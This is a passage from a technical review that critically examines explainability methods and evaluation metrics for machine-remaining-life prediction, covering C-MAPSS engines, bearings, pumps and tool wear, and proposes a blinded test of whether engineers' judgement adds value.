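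The researchers had rescaled each sensor to an average of zero over the training engines, so deleting a cell by setting it to zero replaces the reading with the average one, not with zero pressure or temperature. Deletion therefore moves the forecast towards that of an average engine, up for a worn engine and down for a healthy one. If an engine's readings are already average, deletion changes nothing, however good or bad the heatmap is.

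On FD002 and FD004, the average may be a reading that no engine produces. Nguyen and colleagues describe rescaling across all training engines, not within each flight condition, and Adeel notes that the six recorded settings are nearly discrete, with few flights between them. If a temperature is about 1,400 in one condition and 1,000 in another, a zeroed cell corresponds to 1,200, which belongs to neither. Part of the 61-cycle change on FD002 may therefore come from giving the network an impossible mixture of altitudes. Filling each deleted cell with the average for its own flight condition would fix this.

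A deletion test that ignores the sign of the attributions can penalise a correct heatmap. Suppose three cells change the forecast by −20, +18 and −5 cycles. Deleting the two largest moves the forecast by only 2 cycles, because their effects cancel, whereas deleting the −20 and the −5 moves it by 25. An analyst can avoid this by first deleting only the cells that shorten the forecast, which should raise it, and then only those that lengthen it.

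The study also doesn't report how far deleting a random 20% of the cells moves the forecast. The attention weights would be worse than chance if random deletion moved it by 15 cycles, but would contain real information if it moved it by 3. With 40 engines and no reported spread, the half-cycle difference between integrated gradients and occlusion on FD001 is too small to rank the two methods.

### What stability under noise rewards

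All three methods scored about 0.98 for noise stability, including attention, which did far worse on deletion. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with 1 for the readings. The noisy readings therefore have a correlation of 0.999 with the originals, so almost any smooth calculation on them would give nearly the same ranking. Nguyen and colleagues call the noise level a convention, not a measured property of the sensors. A more demanding test would use each sensor's actual scatter from flight to flight on healthy engines.

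A heatmap that coloured the last ten cycles of every window, whatever the model did, would have perfect stability. Stability scores can also reward a poor model. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, measured stability at a point $x_i$ as

$$L(x_i) = \max_{x_j}\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the list of attributions at $x_i$ and $x_j$ is any nearby set of readings. A low value means that similar engines get similar explanations. If remaining life really is $80-15a-10b$, a model that has learned this formula has an $L$ of 15. A bad model that forecasts $80-3a-2b$ has an $L$ of 3, and so looks five times as stable, because it hardly reacts to wear.

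This matters for the Luxembourg study, the only one here on real factory equipment. In *Through the Lens of Explainability*, Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues forecast how many more runs each of seven industrial furnaces would complete before a failure. They explained three networks with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the forecast backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs.

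| Network | Typical error (runs) | Average sensitivity | Local instability | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36.6 | 0.35 | 9.97 | 0.26 | 4.85 |
| LSTM | 16.9 | 0.78 | 15.49 | 0.66 | 4.32 |
| LSTM with attention | 9.6 | 0.80 | 17.54 | 0.72 | 4.50 |

The convolutional network was the least accurate, but it had the lowest sensitivity and instability, which means its explanations were the most robust. The researchers conclude that developers have to trade accuracy against explainability. But this network's error was almost four times that of the best one, and a network that responds weakly to its inputs can be both inaccurate and stable. The result would be more worrying if the networks had been equally accurate.

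The researchers also describe the convolutional network's explanations as the simplest, but their own scores suggest the opposite. Sparseness is a Gini index, which is 0 when every input gets an equal share of the attribution and close to 1 when a few inputs get nearly all of it, so the convolutional network's 0.26 means its explanations are the least concentrated. The complexity score is normally an entropy, which rises as the attribution spreads out. If it is one here, the convolutional network's 4.85 corresponds to an even spread over about 128 inputs, and the LSTM's 4.32 to about 75.

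### Different methods, different sensors

Jakubowski and colleagues trained five models on FD003 with almost equal accuracy, from 14.8 to 15.4 cycles of typical error. They applied SHAP and LIME to four of them: boosted trees, a random forest, a support vector machine and a simple neural network. The fifth, an explainable boosting machine, adds up one readable curve per sensor and needs no separate explanation method. To compare two explanations, they calculated

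$$C = \frac{1}{1+\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical attributions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. On ten random engines, the scores were far from 1. Two different models explained by the same method, such as boosted trees and a random forest with SHAP, agreed better than one model explained by both SHAP and LIME. The choice of explanation method therefore influenced the result more than some choices of model did.

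The score depends on units, so its absolute value means little. Two explanations that differ by 10 cycles score 0.09, but the same explanations score 0.93 when their attributions are expressed as fractions of a 125-cycle life. The researchers therefore rescaled each method's attributions, but they acknowledge that the size of the attributions still affects the score.

SHAP gave more stable explanations than both LIME and the explainable boosting machine, even though the boosting machine's explanations are exact. A faithful explanation can therefore look less stable than an approximate one. A plot of the neural network's SHAP values had two branches, matching the two faults in FD003, whereas the LIME plot had four regions that the researchers could not explain.

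Kundu and Hoque, in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough*, extended the comparison in 2023 to all four C-MAPSS subsets. They added Anchors, a method that explains a forecast with an if-then rule. In one FD001 example, a neural network forecast 111.87 cycles for an engine with 114 left. According to SHAP, sensor 9, the core speed, shortened the forecast most, and according to LIME it was sensor 11, the compressor pressure. (They also show a LIME plot for boosted trees that they label as the same engine. It can't be, because sensor 2 reads 642.74 in one plot and 537.00 in the other.)

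To choose between methods, they scored each one on four measures and combined the rankings into a "trust score". These are the results for the neural network on two random batches of ten FD001 samples:

| Measure | SHAP, first batch | SHAP, second batch | LIME, first batch | LIME, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.351 | 0.387 | 0.328 |
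| Consistency | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| Identity | 0.798 | 0.753 | 0.080 | 0.612 |

Identity measures whether identical cases get identical explanations, and LIME's score rose from 0.08 to 0.61 just because the researchers drew ten different samples. SHAP had the higher trust score on most subsets, but LIME scored higher on FD003 and on a further batch from FD001. The researchers present this as a way to pick the right method for each batch, but the changes could equally be sampling noise, since ten samples are very few. Their fidelity score compares the top-ranked sensors with the model's "ground truth weights", but a neural network has no list of true sensor weights, so the score depends on what the analyst uses instead.

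### Scoring the explanations

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, tested more methods on more kinds of machine. They trained convolutional networks to forecast the remaining life of bearings, fast-charging batteries and the simulated engines of N-CMAPSS, then scored five explanation methods on eight measures, using 256 samples from each dataset. Two of the methods were not covered above. A saliency map uses the slope of the forecast at the engine's readings, and Grad-CAM combines slopes with the activity of one of the network's layers to colour whole regions of the window.

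The table gives the average of the eight measures for the best version of each method:

| Data | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM | Saliency map | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 0.533 | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.406 |
| Batteries | 0.552 | 0.572 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.460 |
| N-CMAPSS engines | 0.637 | 0.683 | 0.638 | 0.539 | 0.546 |

The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is the most robust method because it had the highest value on several individual measures. But LIME had the best average on two of the three datasets. Grad-CAM also had more chances to score well, since the researchers searched a grid of settings for each network layer and kept the best result, but used only five ways of altering the readings for LIME and SHAP.

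The choice among those five ways made a large difference. On the engine data, LIME averaged 0.683 when it replaced parts of the window with zeros and 0.443 when it used random noise. About half of this gap comes from the identity measure, which falls almost to zero with random noise because each run gives a slightly different explanation. Using zeros may also help LIME on the measures that set readings to zero, much as it helps occlusion on the deletion test.

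The average itself is doubtful because the researchers treat a higher value as better on every measure. Coherence is the change in forecast error after the analyst removes the readings that the explanation marks as unimportant, so a good explanation should score near zero. Congruence is the standard deviation of coherence, so more variation raises the average. Without these two measures, the top-ranked method changes on two of the three datasets, to LIME on the bearings and Grad-CAM on the batteries.

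*DiffLIME* (2025), by the same researchers, Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz, addresses the problem of unrealistic copies by replacing LIME's random changes with signals from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data step by step. The method uses engineering knowledge by guiding this generator with the signal's frequencies, slope, noise level and envelope (the outline of its peaks). On fault diagnosis for rotating machinery, it gave more stable and coherent explanations than LIME and did about as well on selectivity, which resembles the deletion test. These results have not yet been shown for remaining-life predictions. Because the generator trains on synthetic signals, an explanation could also be wrong if those signals don't resemble the real machine's.

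### Smoothing, windows and caps

Data preparation can change an explanation, as can the choice of explanation method. In *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ndao, Youness and colleagues trained the same LSTM design on FD004 with 120 combinations of settings: four smoothing strengths, six window lengths from 20 to 60 cycles, and five caps from 100 to 150. They scored explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) and L2X, which trains a second network to select the most informative inputs.

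With the settings they judged best, the three methods gave these leading sensors for engine 20:

| Method | Leading sensors |
|---|---|
| LIME | Turbine outlet temperature, compressor outlet pressure, high-pressure turbine cooling air, low-pressure compressor outlet temperature |
| KernelSHAP | Bypass ratio, bleed-air energy, cooling air of both turbines |
| L2X | High-pressure compressor outlet temperature, turbine outlet temperature, corrected core speed |

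No sensor is in all three lists, and the LIME and KernelSHAP lists share only one. Yet LIME and KernelSHAP differed by at most 0.03 on five of the six quality measures, so those scores would give a technician almost no help in deciding which list to follow. On the sixth measure, acumen, KernelSHAP scored 0.41 and LIME 0.08.

Two groups interpret the acumen measure in opposite ways. Solís-Martín and colleagues, who introduced it, hold that a good method should rank an important input near the bottom after the analyst has destroyed its information. Ndao and colleagues use the same formula but describe it as a check that the input stays important. They also prefer low values of coherence and congruence, whereas Solís-Martín and colleagues prefer high ones.

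Across the 120 settings, some measures, especially stability, barely changed, and KernelSHAP's scores varied most. The study compares the quality scores, not the heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether a longer window or a different cap would change engine 20's leading sensors.

Smoothing changes what a heatmap cell means. The researchers replaced each reading with a running average that gives the newest reading a weight $\alpha$ and the previous average a weight $1-\alpha$. At their strongest smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$, readings at least ten cycles older than the newest one carry 35% of the weight in each smoothed value, compared with 0.1% at $\alpha=0.5$. If the heatmap highlights a temperature at cycle 180 with the strongest smoothing, the unusual reading may have occurred at cycle 165. A technician who wants to match a heatmap with the maintenance log therefore needs to know how strongly the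 developer smoothed the data.

### When a plant retrains its model

For a plant that updates its models, the most important figures in the October 2026 study are those for agreement between seeds. The study compared heatmaps from two LSTMs with the same design and training data. A rank correlation of 0.63 means that the two heatmaps put a random pair of cells in the same order roughly 73% of the time, and a correlation of 0.56 means roughly 70%. For unrelated heatmaps, the figure would be 50%.

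The heatmaps could still be right, because the two networks may rely on different sensors from a correlated group, like the two temperature-and-pressure formulas with identical forecasts. Faithful heatmaps should then differ. Comparing single cells also exaggerates the difference, since moving importance from cycle 27 to cycle 28 of the same sensor lowers the correlation but wouldn't change what a technician does. Adding up the importance over each sensor's 30 cycles before comparing would be more relevant, and adding up correlated sensors as well would make the comparison even less strict. The LSTM figures also come from a single pair of seeds.

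Developers have many reasons to retrain models used in factories. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), a study of chip manufacturing, describes slow drift as equipment ages and sudden shifts after process adjustments, maintenance and changes in sensor calibration. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) presents a system that checks each facility every week and retrains when accuracy drops, when crews replace tooling or maintain the equipment, or when enough new data have arrived. The system then compares several types of model and keeps the most accurate one, so the type can change from one update to the next.

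In such a plant, a technician might see compressor pressure at the top of the explanation one week and turbine temperature the next, even though the machine had not changed. An accuracy check at each update would not reveal this. An update probably changes the explanation at least as much as a new seed alone would, since it also brings new data and sometimes a new type of model.

The plant can tell a change in the machine from a change in the model by running the old model on the new readings. If turbine temperature also ranks first under the old model, the machine has probably changed. If compressor pressure still ranks first, the update caused the difference. To judge whether an update has changed the explanations by more than chance, the developer can train the new model from several seeds and compute heatmaps for the same set of past windows each time. The developer can then compare the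 gap between the old and new heatmaps with the gaps among the new ones.

Averaging several networks also helps. If the heatmaps of single networks have a correlation of $r$, two separate averages of $K$ networks should have a correlation of about

$$r_K = \frac{K\,r}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

Averaging the heatmaps of five networks would raise agreement from 0.63 to about 0.90 for integrated gradients and from 0.56 to about 0.86 for occlusion. These are estimates because the formula is for ordinary correlations. If the plant also uses the average of the five forecasts, the averaged heatmap is exactly the heatmap of that forecast under both methods, so the technician sees an explanation of the forecast the plant acts on. Averaging requires training and running five networks instead of one.

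## Testing whether engineers' judgement adds anything

Suppose a heatmap passes the deletion tests and an experienced engineer then approves it. The tests show that the heatmap describes the model, and the approval shows that the engineer finds the model's reasons sensible. But the engineer might have found them just as sensible if the model were about to fail on the next machine. To learn whether the engineer's judgement adds anything, researchers have to measure how often engineers approve explanations they should reject.

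### No record of the right answer

Once an engine has failed, engineers can check any earlier forecast by counting back from the failure. They can't check an explanation this way. A workshop can open the engine and find a worn compressor, but nothing it finds will show whether a pressure sensor should have taken 12 cycles off the forecast or 20. There may not even be a single correct answer. The two temperature-and-pressure formulas discussed earlier gave the same forecast for every engine but had different attributions, and both sets of attributions were correct.

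An engineer's objection to an attribution may therefore mean that the model learned a false pattern, the explanation method misdescribed a good model, a sensor is faulty, or the engineer is mistaken about the machine. A research team that chooses among these explanations after seeing the result can always defend its method, which is why the bushing group's claims to have both validated existing knowledge and found new knowledge are hard to assess.

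### How much an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how often engineers also approve explanations from flawed models. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is sound before the review, $a_s$ the share of sound models whose explanations engineers approve, and $a_f$ the share for flawed models. After an approval, the probability that the model is sound is

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{p\,a_s}{p\,a_s + (1-p)\,a_f}$$

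The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the model had a 50% chance of being sound before the review and that engineers approve 90% of the explanations from sound models.

| Explanations from flawed models that engineers approve | Chance the model is sound after an approval | Chance the model is sound after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% | 25% |
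| 20% | 82% | 11% |

If engineers approve 70% of the flawed models, their approval barely changes the odds that a model is sound, but a rejection is still a serious warning.

Asking more engineers helps only if they make different mistakes. With the 70% figure, five independent approvals would raise the probability from 50% to 78%. But engineers who learned from the same manuals tend to accept the same plausible errors. If all five always agree, their approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 56%.

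Researchers can measure $a_f$ only by showing engineers explanations from models the researchers know are flawed. The studies described so far used explanations from models built to work well, so nobody knows which row of the table applies.

### Physical stories after the fact

The top row covers researchers who interpret the ranking alone, with every input already tied to a fault. Razzaq and Zhao (2025) come close to this in *CARLE*. They forecast the remaining life of bearings from vibration recordings, using a network followed by a random forest. Their data came from two public sets of accelerated tests, XJTU-SY and PRONOSTIA, in which bearings ran under heavy loads until they failed.

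They reduced each vibration channel to seven quantities chosen for their physical meaning, such as energy, standard deviation and dominant frequency. Before presenting any results, they linked each quantity to several kinds of damage. For example, a high standard deviation could indicate looseness, contamination or fatigue cracks, and high entropy (a measure of randomness) could indicate spalling (metal flaking from the bearing's surface), looseness, corrosion or poor lubrication.

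They then explained one test point from early in the degradation and one from late. Standard deviation had the most influence at the early point, which they interpreted as a sign of small surface defects or early spalls. At the late point, standard deviation and the mean had more influence than before, which they interpreted as a sign of deeper spalls and expanding cracks. When they aggregated LIME and SHAP values across many forecasts, standard deviation ranked first, the dominant frequency was also important, and entropy ranked last. They concluded that the model reflects the physical processes by which bearings wear out.

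No ranking of these seven quantities could have counted against the model. If entropy had ranked first, the list of meanings would have explained it. When it ranked last, the researchers suggested that their short time windows had weakened it. They used the same knowledge to choose the inputs and to judge the result, which can also happen with the screening checklist in the FD002 study.

At least one of the interpretations looks physically doubtful. Razzaq and Zhao link the dominant frequency to faults such as cracks in the inner ring, but they searched for it only up to about three times the operating frequency. In the XJTU-SY training condition, the shaft turns 35 times a second, so the search stopped near 105 Hz. In any bearing with six or more balls, the balls strike a crack in the inner ring more than three times per turn, so the impact frequency is above the range they searched.

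The early test point raises a different problem. The researchers acknowledge that the model struggles to detect early faults, so their story about early spalls concerns the stage of life where the forecasts can be weakest. One of their plots marks the bearings' fault types, so they could have run a real check by testing whether the explanations for bearings with damaged inner rings differ from those for bearings with damaged outer rings.

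*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) describes a second bearing model, which takes one vibration channel as a line image and the other as numerical features. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to colour the parts of both inputs that influenced the forecast. They show heatmaps for the two datasets in a single figure and do not state how many recordings they examined. The image heatmaps highlighted peaks and fluctuations, and standard deviation was again the most influential numerical feature. Razzaq and Zhao concluded that the explanations support the model's trustworthiness.

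A plot of a vibration signal contains little except peaks and fluctuations, so almost any heatmap would probably have led to the same conclusion. The repeated result for standard deviation is also weak support, because the two studies share datasets and researchers and use similar features. If the result holds, it shows that vibration becomes more variable as these bearings wear, which engineers already knew. It doesn't show that either model would detect a kind of damage absent from its training data.

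### Putting SHAP values into words

Many technicians cannot read a SHAP plot, so some researchers translate the values into sentences and familiar diagrams. In *Bridging the Gap*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Amin (2026) did this for feed-water pumps at a power plant. A pump's thrust bearing moves as the pump degrades, and the model predicted the bearing's position from the flow, the pressure head and the bearing's previous position. A linear regression fitted the data almost perfectly.

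Amin wrote a program that produces text from the SHAP values. For a single forecast, it checks whether each input is above or below its average and whether its SHAP value is positive or negative, then states, for example, that a low value has a negative impact on the prediction. This is accurate, but a pump engineer may take "negative impact" to mean harm, whereas a lower forecast here means less bearing movement, which is good.

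Even specialists can misread the plots. Amin reads one local plot as showing that a higher previous position lowers the forecast, but the global plot shows that a higher position raises it. A linear model has only one slope for each input, so these can't both be true. The previous position was probably below average in that case, as the program's own wording would have conveyed.

A second program plots each forecast on the pump's performance curve, a diagram pump engineers use every day. It sums the SHAP values of all inputs and colours the point red if the total is above zero, which means the forecast bearing movement is above average, and green if it is below.

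Amin wanted engineers to check the explanations, but specialists in this field are few and could not spare the time. Amin therefore compared the colours with a rule derived from the pump affinity laws. Under these laws, flow is proportional to the pump's speed, pressure head to the square of the speed and power to the cube. Amin calculated the changes in power and coloured a point red if its change was larger than average. The two sets of colours agreed for 71.2% of the points, which Amin calls moderate-to-high agreement.

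The comparison tested the forecasts, not the explanations. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the forecast and the base value, so a red point means only that the forecast was above average. Any method that divided up the same difference, even at random, would have produced the same colours.

The rule is also doubtful as engineering knowledge. By the affinity laws, a pump that runs 10% faster uses 33% more power at the same efficiency, so a rise in power doesn't by itself indicate waste or wear.

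The 71.2% agreement between the two methods may be close to chance. If both coloured 80% of the points green at random, they would agree on 68%.

Amin attributes the mismatch mainly to noisy data and the limits of SHAP, then repeats the exercise on the Iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. SHAP agreed with published rules about petal size for 97% of the 30 test flowers. But petal size separates these species almost completely, so the result doesn't show why the pump colours disagreed. Amin recommends working directly with domain experts next.

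### A language model writes the report

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, did recruit engineers. Their system classifies the wear of a milling tool as incipient, normal or severe, but does not forecast remaining life. A recurrent network classifies the wear from ten vibration features. A conventional program then replaces one feature at a time with its average to measure how the result changes, calculates the trends, and compares the network's classification with a random forest's. It flags the case for review if the two disagree or the network's confidence is below 85%.

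A language model writes a report for the operator only after the numbers and the action (continue, replace or review now) are fixed, and it may not change them. When the researchers gave the language model only the predicted state and its confidence, 228 of the 349 readable reports contained claims about features or trends with no basis in the input. With the full record and detailed instructions, 550 of 552 reports matched the record exactly, and the other two were unreadable.

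Three machining engineers, each with more than ten years of experience, then rated reports for 100 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The reports came from the language model and two fixed templates, and the engineers didn't know which was which. The basic template listed the features one by one, and the improved one grouped them by their effect and summarised the trends.

| Rating | Basic template | Improved template | Language model |
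|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Makes clear what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Confidence in deciding whether to replace the tool | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |

The improved template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's gain over the basic template, so most of the benefit came from organising the evidence well. The comparison is careful, but it only tests presentation. The engineers never learned the tool's true condition and nobody scored their decisions, so the ratings show that better reports made them more confident but not whether they were right more often.

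The distinction matters because the classifications were nearly all correct. The network scored 98% on passes from tools that were also in the training data, but 56% when the researchers held back a whole tool. Chen and colleagues argue that the drop does not affect their evaluation of the reports, because the language model describes the record whether or not the classification is accurate. Their argument holds for factual accuracy but not for the reports' value to an operator, since a clear and confident report of a wrong diagnosis could be worse than a confusing one.

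The warning flag may offer some protection. It caught 9 of 10 errors on the first dataset and 24 of 25 on a second, where it flagged 31% of all cases. The obvious next experiment is to give engineers reports about tools the network has never seen and ask whether they would replace each one. The first dataset includes a microscope measurement of wear after every pass, so the researchers could score each answer against it.

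Chen and colleagues were also more careful than the bearing studies about linking features to physical causes. Three of their ten features were the mean vibration along each axis. Razzaq and Zhao associate a rising mean with corrosion, heat damage or friction, but Chen and colleagues assign it no physical meaning, because the mean of an accelerometer signal mostly reflects the sensor's offset and slow drift. They suspect that it partly tracks cutting time, which could help explain the poor results on new tools. They also instruct the language model not to add physical causes, which should keep invented ones out of the explanations operators read.

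### What staff do with an explanation

According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that written explanations supporting an AI's answer make people rely on it too much, because they believe plausible text without checking its logic. The paper proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the expectation that people will ignore fewer good recommendations without an equal rise in the bad ones they accept. In maintenance, that might mean explaining a forecast only after a technician has decided to overrule it.

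*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) uses a design that maintenance researchers could copy. In this study of business process predictions, 179 people made decisions about cases before and after seeing an explanation in one of three styles. The predictions were correct in two of the four cases and wrong in the others, so the design can separate helpful explanations from merely persuasive ones. With only two wrong predictions, though, a single misleading case could strongly affect the result.

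The researchers note that very few studies measure whether explanations are effective, as opposed to understandable. The few experiments on maintenance decisions often use simulated tasks or prototypes, and they don't consistently show that people perform better when they can see a model's reasoning. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that explanation systems must also fit the workflow and the mental demands on maintenance staff. A technician with ten minutes before an aircraft departs may not use an explanation that works well in a laboratory, so an experiment should impose the same time limit.

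### A test that the method could fail

A sound test would have to make it possible for the explanations, the engineers or both to do badly. It could combine the written expectations and planted flaws suggested earlier with real maintenance decisions:

1. Engineers who had no part in building the models write down what they expect for each failure mode and what would make them reject a model. Someone outside the team keeps the list.
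2. A developer trains a set of models and plants faults in half of them. In one, a sensor's calibration might drift with age in the training data but not on other machines.
3. The developer confirms that the flawed models forecast about as well as the sound ones on ordinary test data, and clearly worse on data without the planted pattern.
4. An organiser mixes the models and assigns them to reviewers at random. Neither the reviewers nor the people who hand out the material know which models are flawed.
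5. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the model and decides whether to keep particular machines running, inspect them or withdraw them. The reviewer does this before seeing the explanation and again afterwards.
6. The workshop opens the machines, and inspectors who have not seen the forecasts record the condition of each part.
7. The organiser scores every decision against those findings, using costs agreed in advance.

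Step 3 prevents reviewers from spotting a flawed model by its error alone. It also guards against planting a harmless "fault", since rejecting a model for that would be a mistake.

To separate the engineers' contribution from the model's, the organiser needs several groups working on the same machines:

| Who decides | What they have |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The forecast |
| Engineers | The sensor records |
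| Engineers | The records and the forecast |
| Engineers | The records, the forecast and its explanation |
| Engineers | The records, the forecast and an explanation copied from another machine |

If engineers with everything do no better than the fixed rule, their judgement adds nothing to the forecast. If they do no better than engineers with only the records, the model adds nothing to their judgement. The group with the copied explanation is a placebo control. Those engineers should notice that the explanation doesn't match the machine. If they approve it as often as engineers approve the genuine one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

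A test of explanations should count the cost of each kind of error, because an explanation can improve one kind of decision and harm another. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, propose evaluating interpretable models by cost because these models are often somewhat less accurate. In an invented example, 10 of 100 engines are about to fail. Without explanations, engineers catch seven of them and needlessly open nine healthy engines. With explanations, they catch eight and open 20 healthy ones. Preventing one more failure has required 11 more needless inspections, which saves money if a missed failure costs as much as 20 inspections but not if it costs as much as five.

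Teardown findings are also biased, because a workshop normally opens only the machines that somebody decided to withdraw and never finds out which of the others were close to failure. The organiser should therefore also open a random sample of the machines that reviewers left running. A teardown shows how worn a part is but not how many cycles it had left, so the scoring should use a wear limit instead of the exact remaining life.

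The test should include at least one failure mode that was absent from the training data, because that is where engineers have most to offer. An attribution can only divide the forecast among the inputs the model has. If a pump loses lubricant and no sensor measures it, the forecast will be attributed to whichever readings changed. Henry and colleagues left fan faults out of the training data, and their experiment could be adapted into such a test. An organiser could show engineers the forecasts that overestimated remaining life, along with the stalled damage scores, and count how many forecasts they overrule.

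The number of flawed models also matters. If reviewers approve two of 10 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If they also approve 90% of sound models, an approval could raise the probability that a model is sound from 50% to between 62% and 97%. With 10 approvals out of 50 flawed models, the same 20% rate, that range narrows to between 73% and 90%. Repeated judgements by the same few engineers aren't independent, so researchers need more reviewers as well as more models. Recruiting reviewers may be the greatest practical obstacle, since Amin found it hard to recruit any.

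### What a simulator can supply

Simulators solve several of these problems. The developer can plant any fault, knows the health of every component at every moment, and can run thousands of engines to failure. Simulators also allow a test of causes that is impossible in a workshop. The developer can run an engine with a worn compressor and a worn fan, then run the same engine again with a healthy compressor. If it lasts 60 cycles longer, the compressor wear shortened its life by 60 cycles. This explains the engine's life, but not a model's forecast of it.

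But a simulator includes only the failures its programmers thought of, and it has badly fitted parts or repairs that the crew forgot to log only if the programmers added them. Simulated engines can therefore test whether engineers notice a failure that is new to the model, but not one that is new to the engineers too.

Simulated data also makes it too easy for engineers and models to agree. Engineers who know the standard wear equations share much of their knowledge with the people who wrote the simulator. If their expectations match what a model learned from simulated data, the match may show only that the model recovered those equations. The engineers could be wrong about real engines in the same way as the simulator, and the test would still count them as right.

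Accelerated test rigs, such as those for the bearings and bushings, offer a compromise. They use real parts that fail within a practical time, and researchers can open every one. But the heavy loads that speed up failure may also cause damage that is rare in normal use, so researchers would have to repeat the test on machines from ordinary service.
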